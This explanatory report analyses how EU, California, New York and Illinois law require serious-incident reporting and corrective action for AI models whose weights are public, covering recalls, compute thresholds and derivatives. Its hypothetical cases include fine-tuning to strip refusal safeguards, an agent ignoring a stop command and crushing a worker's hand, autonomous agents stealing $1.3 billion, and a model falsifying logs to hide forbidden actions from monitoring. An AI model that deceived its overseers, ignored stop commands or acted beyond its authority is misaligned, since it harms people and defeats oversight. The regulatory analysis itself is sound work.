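# Serious-incident reporting and corrective action for AI models whose weights are already public

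## Open weights and the laws that apply after release

Serious-incident reporting means that the maker of a product tells a public authority when the product has caused grave harm. Corrective action is what the maker then does to stop the harm, limit it or keep it from happening again. Regulators of medicines, cars and household goods have relied on both for decades. Since August 2025, the European Union has applied them to companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's own reporting duty began in January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois begin in January 2027.

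These rules are easiest to follow when a model runs on its developer's own servers. Several companies, including Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, publish models as files that anyone can download. An incident may then be discovered months later, in a copy that someone else has altered and runs on a machine the developer has never had access to. If the model is large enough, its developer has the same duties as any other developer but far fewer ways to carry them out.

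### What a developer can still do after release

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts and which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further, which changes its behaviour.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, arranges the ways of releasing a model on a scale. At the closed end, outsiders cannot use the model at all. Next come models that people use through an application, or through an interface that lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. Some developers also let customers use that interface to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples.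 These models are hosted, meaning that users can reach them only through servers controlled by the developer or a company it has authorised, and cannot download the weights. Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 are examples. At the open end, anyone can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Such models are open-weight, whatever uses their licences permit. Few are open source in the strict sense, because most developers withhold the training code and data, and some, including Meta, attach restrictive licence conditions.

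Suppose users find a prompt that gets a hosted model to help them break into a hospital's network. Every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can search its logs for the prompt and close the accounts that used it. It can put a filter in front of the model the same afternoon. If the fault lies in the weights, it can train a corrected version and swap it in for every user at once. As a last resort, it can switch the model off.

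If an open-weight model has the same fault, the developer has no logs to search and no accounts to close, because copies on other people's computers send nothing back. The developer can publish a filter with the weights, but the person running the copy decides whether to install it. The developer can also put a corrected version on the download page, but the old file will still work. According to Bengio and colleagues, one benefit of open weights is that people can run a model on their own devices and keep sensitive data away from third-party servers. A hospital or law firm may choose an open-weight model for that reason, but this also means the developer can't see how the model is being used.

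Many open-weight models are also available as hosted services. On its own service, the developer has all the powers of a host. A cloud company that runs the same weights can log and block its customers, and may do so if the developer asks, but the developer cannot do it directly. The developer has no control over copies that people run privately.

Bengio and colleagues write that once the weights are up for public download, "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all ...". This follows from the way digital files spread and needs no experiment to support it. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where most people look for models, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but give no figure. Motivated users can still find a copy that someone has uploaded elsewhere or kept on a disk. How many people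 a takedown stops is an empirical question, and the answer is much less settled.

The same chapter describes two further difficulties. First, hosted and open-weight models can both be trained to refuse harmful requests, but someone who holds the weights can undo that training by fine-tuning, or remove the code that blocks harmful uses. The version that causes an incident may therefore lack protections that the developer built in and tested. Second, companies that build products on open weights inherit any flaws in them, and the developer cannot guarantee that these companies will adopt an update. A model made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or otherwise altering published weights is called a derivative, and it can carry the original fault under a different name.

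### The product-safety pattern

The duties legislators have placed on AI developers follow a pattern from product safety. For example, a kettle manufacturer learns from complaints, returns and accident reports that the handle of one model comes loose, causing scalds. It uses serial numbers to identify the faulty production run and the shops that received it. It notifies the national authority, stops deliveries, and asks buyers to return the kettles or fit a replacement part. The authority can check how many kettles came back and press for more if the number is low.

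The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has adopted this vocabulary. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current Act, contains the definitions. Post-market monitoring covers everything providers do to collect and review experience from the use of their systems, so that they notice when they need to take corrective or preventive action. Withdrawal is any measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall is any measure that aims to get a system back from those who have it, take it out of service or disable it. Legislators wrote all three definitions for AI systems, which are working products such as a chatbot or a program for screening job applicants. A model is only one component of such a product. The definitions of withdrawal and recall also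 depend on a measure's aim, not its success. A company that tries to recall a system and gets few copies back has still carried out a recall under the Act, though an authority may consider the attempt poor.

Recalls work better for hosted models than for kettles, because the developer can change every copy by changing what runs on its servers. A developer that has published its weights lacks most of what the kettle maker relied on, including serial numbers and a list of buyers. A platform may count downloads, but it cannot track the copies that people pass on afterwards. Many copies have also been modified since release, some so heavily that they are hard to recognize.

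How well a recall notice for published weights works also depends on users' motives. Unlike the owner of a dangerous kettle, who has every reason to return it, someone who uses a model to write malware has every reason to keep that version and ignore the notice announcing a safer one. The notice can be expected to work best on companies and researchers who want to run a sound model, and they were the users least likely to cause the incident. It is still quite useful when the harm comes from a malfunction, since nobody running a faulty medical assistant wants the fault, but it does very little against deliberate misuse.

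### Who owes which duty

Most of the parties these laws address are either providers or frontier developers. The EU's AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge. The US state laws define a frontier developer as someone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large" frontier developer and has more obligations.

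| Law | Who owes the duty | What they must do | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, including open-source models | Track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office | 2 August 2025 for models that reached the EU market on or after that day; 2 August 2027 for older ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Report serious incidents, usually to national market surveillance authorities | 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
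| California, SB 53 | Every frontier developer | Report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Every frontier developer whose model someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state | Report critical safety incidents to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Every frontier developer | Report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 1 January 2027 |

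"Serious incident" and "critical safety incident" are separate legal terms, and the American one is a good deal narrower.

### The European Union

The central provision for models is Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, which requires providers to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The preceding paragraph requires the same providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from the use of the model. Neither duty depends on where the model runs. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's preamble, applies the reporting duty whenever "the development or use of the model causes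 a serious incident", without distinguishing use on the provider's servers from use elsewhere.

Only providers of systemic-risk models owe this duty. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers on general-purpose models that the Act presumes systemic risk once a model has taken more than 10^25 operations to train. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model lacks the capabilities that justify the classification. The Commission can also designate a smaller model. Offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market, so a developer in Hangzhou or California that puts its weights online for Europeans is a provider under the Act.

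The Act has an exemption for open-source models, which developers of open weights sometimes rely on. It releases them from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, from supplying documentation to companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. It applies only where the licence allows people to use, modify and distribute the model freely and the developer does not charge for it. It does not apply to systemic-risk models, whose providers, according to the Commission, "must comply with all obligations regardless of whether the model is open-source". Bengio and colleagues describe an open debate over whether open-weight models deserve stricter rules than others or lighter ones, such as relief from reporting. For the largest models, EU legislators have kept the reporting duty the same whether or not the weights are open.

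Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, the one relevant to incidents, applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Some of these companies also publish weights, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with its gpt-oss models. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. If their models fall into the systemic-risk class, they have the same duties under the Act, but they must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate, and they have not committed to the code's more detailed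 procedures. The code is therefore a weaker guide to the conduct of open-weight developers than to that of the large hosted services.

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. During that year it also undertook to treat signatories who had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand information, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline matters more for open weights than for hosted models, because hosts tend to retire old models while downloaded ones stay in use. DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, so any duties it has for that model under these rules take hold more than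 two and a half years later.

Article 73 places a separate duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that employers use to screen applicants. The duty usually falls on the company that builds the product, even when someone else made the model inside it. The Act exempts many open-source AI systems, but not high-risk ones. The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, the only systems Article 73 covers, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists in an annex, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

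Many systems already in use when the rules start will not be covered unless their providers substantially modify them. Orrick also notes that the AI Office, rather than a national authority, will receive the incident reports where the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying model. A developer of open weights that also sells a high-risk product built on them would then report to the AI Office for both the model and the product. An unrelated company building on the same weights would normally report to a national authority, and the model's developer might hear of the incident late or not at all.

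The Digital Omnibus deals directly with open release in one passage, recital 12. It accompanies a new ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. When users get round a system's safeguards, the recital calls for adequate corrective measures that are reasonable given the system's "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". For providers who keep effective control, for instance through a website, it suggests following up cases of misuse. A recital guides the reading of a law but creates no duty by itself, and this one concerns a single ban. It also leaves open whether publishing the weights lowers what an authority may expect afterwards or raises what it may expect beforehand. Still, a provider facing questions about an incident with published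 weights would have good reason to cite it, since it shows that EU legislators knew that how a provider can correct a system depends on how it was released.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer, large or not, to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". The threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European one and includes computing the developer uses for later fine-tuning. An open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's presumption of systemic risk but outside the Californian law. The legislature encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but does not require it.

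Publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deploying it under California's definition, which covers making the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other ...". Weights offered for public download are available for all four purposes. The definition makes an exception where the main purpose is for the third party to develop or evaluate the model. This might cover sending weights to a testing laboratory but is unlikely to cover a public release. On or before deployment, the developer must publish a transparency report that includes a way for the public to contact it.

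The incident clause requires only a report. Corrective action falls under a separate requirement that applies only to large frontier developers. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A large developer of open weights must therefore follow the response its own framework describes. If that framework covers only suspending accounts and patching servers, it commits the developer to little that would help with a downloaded model.

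New York adopted much the same text as California a little later. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. The amending bill as introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's thresholds and its definition of "deploy" word for word. It adds that the law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Published weights can easily meet this condition, since a copy running on a laptop in Buffalo would seem to be enough. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring takes the state laws to cover practically every major frontier developer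 in the world, because their models are accessible to users in those states.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents. The incident clause sets no later starting date, so the duty begins when the Act takes effect. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives that date as 1 January 2027.

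People who alter published weights seldom owe any of these model-level duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. In California and New York, a person counts as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be responsible for an open-weight model that someone has modified for harmful purposes. When a modified copy does harm, the original developer will often be the only party that might have to report it, and it has to decide whether the incident concerns its own model.

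## Deciding whether an event must be reported

A developer that learns of a harm linked to its published weights must decide whether the event is legally reportable and whether it is responsible for the model involved. EU law differs widely from the California and New York laws on which events count. A single death can be enough to require a report under EU law, but most deaths would not be enough under either state law. The laws differ less on derivative models, since each leaves reporting largely to the original developer.

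### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
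- serious harm to property or the environment

There is no minimum number of victims. The definition covers only AI systems, but the reporting duty in Article 55 falls on providers of models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) close this gap by having the AI Office apply the same list to any incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose model. The office also counts serious cybersecurity breaches that affect the model or its physical infrastructure, including theft of the weights. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

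Companies that have signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* have accepted broader wording in its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). They must report when their model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms, or when they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that it did. The glossary counts use by "other actors" as use of the model, which includes a stranger running a downloaded copy. Suspicion matters more for published weights than for hosted models, because the developer has no logs that could confirm the model's involvement.

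The word "involvement" also removes a difficulty with deliberate misuse. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a European Commission draft of September 2025, describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. If someone asks a downloaded model for ransomware and gets working ransomware, a provider might argue that there was no incident because the model did what its user wanted. A signatory can hardly argue this, since its model was plainly involved. Providers that have not signed the code can, but the argument is weak because recital 115 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) attaches the duty to serious incidents caused by a model's use, and does not limit this to use that goes wrong.

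Under the draft guidance, an incident also counts as the cause of a harm only if, without it, the harm would not have happened in the form it did, or probably would not have. The link can be indirect, as when software misreads a medical scan and a physician then chooses the wrong treatment. The test is awkward to apply when several comparable models are free to download, because an attacker could have used another one. But the test concerns the harm that actually occurred, so if the attacker used malware that this model wrote, the existence of a substitute should not matter.

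Under the same draft, causation covers only harm from a system's intended purpose or reasonably foreseeable misuse, not harm from wrong and unexpected use. The draft applies to high-risk systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models, so a model provider can use this limit only by analogy. The limit would probably not help with a derivative that someone has stripped of its safeguards. Signatories of the Code of Practice commit to building safeguards robust enough to withstand fine-tuning attacks, and the code lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of systemic risk, so they can't easily call such an attack unforeseeable after release.

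The draft guidance explains how bad the harm must be in more detail than anything the Commission has published for models. Serious harm to health includes an injury that puts someone in hospital and a psychological illness that keeps them from significant activities of daily life. The permanent loss of patient records can make a disruption irreversible, but a power cut that ends the same evening would not normally qualify. Damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The draft sets a higher bar for fundamental rights than the Act's wording suggests, requiring a report only for significant interference on a large scale. One of its examples is recruitment software that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity.

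Under the cybersecurity category, downloading public weights is not a breach, whatever the downloader intends. The Code of Practice defines exfiltration as accessing or transferring weights or associated assets from "their secure storage". Weights on a public download page are not in secure storage, and the code's security commitments for a model end when anyone can download it. Theft of something the developer has not released, such as a version without safety training, remains reportable.

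It is less clear whether this category covers attacks on outsiders. The European Commission refers to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which suggests it means attacks on the developer. The code covers any serious breach, including a cyberattack, that the model's involvement led to. Under the code's wording, a signatory would have to report its model's part in a serious breach of a bank's systems even if none of the other listed harms followed, but under the Commission's wording it probably would not.

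A near miss, which the code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, needs no report of its own. If a serious incident occurs, the signatory must report any pattern of near misses that it can reasonably connect to the incident. Signatories also recognise in the code that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier to file one in a doubtful case.

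### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

The California Legislature lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the New York State Senate repeats the list in its amending bill. Both were thinking mainly of hosted models, and some of the wording doesn't fit published weights well.

One kind of reportable incident is unauthorized access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. Downloading weights from a public page is authorized, and so is modifying them if the licence allows it, so neither would qualify. A theft before release would still qualify if someone was hurt as a result. An intrusion would also qualify if the intruder replaced the official files with tampered ones and the tampered model then injured someone.

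It is harder to decide whether a change to the weights is unauthorized when it breaches a licence. If a licence forbids users to remove a model's safeguards and someone removes them anyway, one can argue that the change was unauthorized, because the licence is what authorises people to alter the weights. Neither statute defines "unauthorized", but both also use the word where they require large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". That passage uses the language of computer security and concerns weights that are still private, which weakens the argument. The licence reading would also have an odd result, because a developer that forbade harmful changes would have more to report than one that permitted everything.

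The security reading is better, though no court appears to have decided the point. On either reading, the provision covers access, modification and exfiltration but not use, so it excludes a user who lawfully downloads the weights and only runs them for a forbidden purpose. A developer whose licence bans removing safeguards still has some reason to report an injury caused by a copy without them, because a single injury is enough to trigger reporting and the other reading is at least arguable.

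Loss of control of a frontier model is also reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. The statutes do not specify whose control must be lost. A developer gives up control of every downloaded copy when it publishes the weights. If publication counted as loss of control, almost any injury involving a downloaded copy would be reportable, and the much higher threshold for catastrophic risk would have little purpose for open-weight models. The definition of catastrophic risk is a better guide, because it includes a model that evades the control of "its frontier developer or user". On this reading, the test is whether the person running the copy has lost control of it. An injury would be reportable if an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools and little supervision) caused it after ignoring its operator's command to stop, but not if the agent was obeying a violent operator. Of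 the four kinds of reportable incident, this one is the most likely to cover an accident with a downloaded copy.

Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that requires no injury or damage. It covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour during a test designed to provoke it does not count. A downloaded copy has no developer monitoring to subvert. The provision covers only deception of the developer, so it does not apply if the copy lies to the person running it or disables that person's logging. A filter that the developer published with the weights might count as one of its controls, but a model that tricked the filter on someone else's machine would hardly be deceiving the developer.

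In practice, the deception provision applies only to models running on the developer's own computers. It can still matter for open-weight models, since many developers also host their models or use them internally. If a model hides its actions from monitoring there, unaltered copies elsewhere may well do the same. Here the state laws go further than EU law, which doesn't count such a discovery as a serious incident until it leads to one of the listed harms.

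### Catastrophic risk

The remaining kind is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. The California Legislature defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, including its deployment, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or damage to property or its loss comes to more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

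- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Publishing weights counts as deployment, so the definition covers harm done with a downloaded copy. If a terrorist follows a model's expert instructions and kills 60 people with a nerve agent, that is a critical safety incident, even if the developer never dealt with the terrorist. For cyberattacks, the definition excludes cases with human oversight, so an attack is not reportable if a criminal directs each step and uses the model to write the code, even if the attack costs $2 billion. The same damage is reportable if the criminal instead sets an agent running and lets it choose its own targets.

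The single-incident requirement also matters for published weights because harm from them tends to be spread over many copies. If 10,000 unconnected frauds, each using a different copy, cost their victims $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. Under the EU's definition, each fraud would have to be assessed separately as possible serious harm to property.

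The definition excludes risks from information that was already public in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (broadly what the EU calls a general-purpose model). A developer may therefore rely on a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not on a rival's open-weight model that gives the same answer. The definition also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This last exclusion will come up often with downloaded copies, which run inside software that other people have chosen or written. If a stranger connects a model to faulty factory controls and the controls cause an explosion, the developer may have nothing to report. In both states, a fall in share value does not count as damage to property.

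Lawyers disagree somewhat about how certain this is. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia of the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the words "foreseeable" and "material" let companies disregard risks they can plausibly consider neither. After an incident, a developer could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what a stranger would do with the weights. That argument looks weak for weapons and cyberattacks, since the legislature named both. Vivek Mohan of Gibson Dunn says in the same article that it is unclear how New York's regulator will enforce vaguer standards, such as what makes a safety incident reportable.

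The first version of New York's law would have required more reports. According to Cybersecurity Law Report, it covered any incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", however small the increase. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If a downloaded model had given someone a workable recipe for a nerve agent and the police had stopped them in time, the event would probably have been reportable under the first version, but it is not under the amended law. Developers of open weights therefore have fewer doubtful cases to assess, but the state loses early warnings about models that nobody can withdraw.

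### Derivatives under EU law

Under the European Commission's guidelines, any change that the original provider, or someone acting on its behalf, makes to a model after the start of its main training run is part of the same model, whether it is made before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that such changes could have created a new model under the earlier working paper, but cannot under the final guidelines. A developer that publishes its own fine-tuned or compressed version is therefore as responsible for that version as for the original.

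Someone who alters another provider's weights becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original, which will rarely happen.

If a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a third of that is 10^25, so a modifier would have to use more than 10^25 operations on the changes alone. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the modifier would need about a third as much data as the original developer. If the original run used 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the modifier would need about 5 trillion.

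Now suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens to stop it refusing requests. This uses 1/300,000 as much data as the original training and takes about 10^20 operations. The hobbyist would have to do 100,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. Modifiers who don't know how many operations the original training took, and can't estimate it, use a fixed threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, this is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The hobbyist would have to do more than 30,000 times as much training to reach that threshold.

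The amount of computing is a poor measure of this change, because a model that no longer refuses to help with weapons may present a very different systemic risk even though the change took almost no computing. Because the criterion is only indicative, the AI Office could argue that the hobbyist has met the underlying test and become a provider. The Commission has given little sign that it intends to make this argument. Its *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it identifies with crossing the one-third line. In any case, an anonymous uploader would be unlikely to report incidents.

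The guidelines do not expressly make the original provider responsible for other people's derivatives. Where another actor has modified a model, they state only that "different considerations apply". The Code of Practice treats fine-tuned versions and versions with fewer safeguards as versions of the same model, but does not specify whether this includes versions made by someone other than the original provider.

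The rule on indirect involvement is the stronger ground for a duty to report. A stripped derivative that helps to kill someone runs on weights the original provider trained, and most of its abilities come from that training. The Commission's reason for the one-third criterion also supports a duty. It considers that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above that threshold will change the systemic risk, which implies that the provider generally can for smaller modifications. A provider would have a better case for not reporting if the harmful ability came mainly from the modifier's own data, such as a private collection of laboratory protocols. Even so, a signatory that suspects its model contributed would be safer to report the event and explain its doubt.

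If a modification to a systemic-risk model meets the criterion, the European Commission presumes that the new model presents systemic risk too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and report serious incidents like any other provider of such a model. Few modifications meet the criterion now, but the Commission expects the number may grow.

Other ways of making derivatives are harder to fit to the criterion. Merging combines the weights of two or more models and needs hardly any computing. Under the guidelines, the computing used to train all the merged models counts towards the systemic-risk threshold, but the criterion for modifiers refers to the computing used for the modification. On that wording, a hobbyist who merges two large models on a home computer stays below the modifier threshold. In distillation, one model learns from the outputs of another. This produces new weights,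 and the guidelines do not count the computing that went into the parent model. The maker of a distilled model is therefore more likely to be the provider of a separate, smaller model than the modifier of a large one.

The original developer also stops being the model's provider if it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans. That company then becomes the provider. A written exclusion may not be enough if Europeans can still freely download the weights, since offering a download in the EU is itself a way of placing a model on the market.

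### Derivatives under the state laws

The state laws exclude the hobbyist by an even wider margin, since 10^20 operations is a millionth of the threshold for a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers either. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, New York's first version also covered models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model at a cost of at least $5 million. The amending bill has no such rule.

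Two companies may together reach the threshold without either owing a report. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and a second fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^25. The laws count both the original run and later fine-tuning, so the result, at 1.1 × 10^26, appears to be a frontier model. But the second company itself used far less than 10^26, so on a literal reading it is not a frontier developer. A regulator might count the first company's run towards the second's total, but the text gives only modest support for that. In the EU, the second company would normally become a provider, because it used 37.5% of the original compute.

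If the original developer used more than 10^26 operations, it must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". The legislators evidently did not think that modifying a model ends this duty, because the list of critical safety incidents includes harm from modified weights. A developer could argue that a model altered by a stranger is no longer its own, but "pertaining to" requires only a loose connection, and an ordinary fine-tune leaves the developer's training in place.

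New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, addressed modified models in a memorandum when she signed the first version of the RAISE Act. The memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces, describes changes she had agreed with the legislature. It states that where an "unaffiliated third party" has modified a frontier model, the developer's incident report, "if any", "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge". Hochul thus assumed that developers might file reports about other people's derivatives, but she did not say that they always must.

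The amending bill that followed, S8828, contains no such clause in the version the New York State Senate introduced in January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the signed law gives the same definition of a critical safety incident and mentions no special rule for modified models. The memorandum therefore shows how the governor understood the agreement, but it does not have the force of the statute.

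The omission probably makes little practical difference. The bill calls for a short, plain statement of what happened and does not prevent a developer from including what it does not know. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can also make reporting rules, and could include the governor's sentence in one. The result is much the same under the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories report to the best of their knowledge and record what is missing. The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that "the duty is to report what is known".

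Section 1427 of the New York bill gives developers some protection, because nothing in the law prevents a large frontier developer from asserting that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm. The developer of a model whose safeguards were removed could point to whoever removed them, or to the person who then used the model. But this provision appears among the rules on penalties and concerns blame for the harm, so it does not affect whether an incident must be reported. A developer that stayed silent because someone else was at fault would be taking a considerable risk.

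### Six invented events

In each case below, a company has published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and copies of the model run in Europe, California and New York. The two states share a column because their definitions give the same answer in every case, assuming New York's law is in force.

| Event | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
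| A stranger fine-tunes the model to remove its safeguards. A criminal uses the result to write ransomware and directs the attack personally. A hospital permanently loses its records and a patient dies. | Report. The model was indirectly involved in a death, and the loss of records may also be an irreversible disruption. | Probably no report. There is one death, and a human directed the attack. A licence that banned the change would give a weak argument for reporting. |
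| The unaltered model gives a man expert help with a nerve agent. Police arrest him before he can release it, and nobody is hurt. | No report. This is a near miss. | No report, because no harm has occurred. |
| A warehouse runs its machinery with an agent built on a downloaded copy. The agent ignores a command to stop and crushes a worker's hand. | Report, as serious harm to health. | Report, if loss of control includes loss of the user's control. |
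| Agents running on a lightly fine-tuned copy, with nobody supervising them, steal $1.3 billion from a payment company in one operation. | Report, as serious harm to property. | Report. The theft exceeds $1 billion and had no meaningful human oversight. |
| During ordinary work inside the company, the model falsifies logs to hide forbidden actions from the company's monitoring. The episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but causes no harm. | No report on these facts. It may be a near miss. | Report, as deception of the developer. |
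| An intruder steals an unreleased version of the model that has had no safety training. Nobody has yet been hurt. | Report, as a serious cybersecurity breach. | No report unless the theft results in death or bodily injury, or a catastrophic risk materialises. |

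## Learning of incidents in deployments the developer cannot see

A downloaded copy of a model sends nothing back to its developer, so the developer has to learn of an incident from a victim, a journalist, a security firm or an authority before it can report it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even researchers have trouble finding out how far an open-weight model has spread and what people use it for.

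### What signatories agree to look for

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers the search for incidents in two places. One is Measure 3.5, on post-market monitoring in general. Signatories gather information about the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects to judge whether its systemic risks are still acceptable. The measure lists eleven example methods, which signatories must take into account, but they need not use every one.

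Measure 9.1 applies the same list to serious incidents and adds two firmer tasks. Signatories will review outside sources, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They will also help users, companies that modify the model or build on it, and others to report incidents, by telling them which channels they can use to reach the signatory or the authorities.

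The table sorts the eleven methods and the added sources by how well they work for copies that people run privately.

| Method | Use for downloaded copies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and incident forms (two methods) | Works | Victims who don't know which model was inside the product |
| Bug bounties | Works | Harm that has already happened |
| Community evaluations and public leaderboards | Works | What people have actually done with the model |
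| Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Works | Private copies and closed groups |
| Support for outside research | Works | Recent events, since studies take time |
| Police and media reports, research papers, incident databases (Measure 9.1) | Works | Cases in which nobody identified the model |
| Feedback from end users | Partly | Users of other companies' products, who seldom write to the model's developer |
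| Dialogue with affected groups | Partly | Groups the developer doesn't know about |
| Information about breaches of the model's use restrictions | Partly | Breaches that never become public |
| Privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs | Logging fails, though a watermark may survive in the output | Nearly everything on a private machine |
| Monitoring features hidden from outsiders, such as concealed chains of thought | Fails | Everything, since the example given is for models whose weights are not public |

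Six of the eleven methods, and the sources in Measure 9.1, need no access to anyone's use of the model, so the list also applies to developers of open weights. But the two methods that fail for these developers are the ones that can detect harm without a complaint. A host can find evidence of fraud in its logs while the victim still believes the caller was a relative. Nearly everything else on the list depends on a person noticing a harm, suspecting that AI played a part and making the suspicion known.

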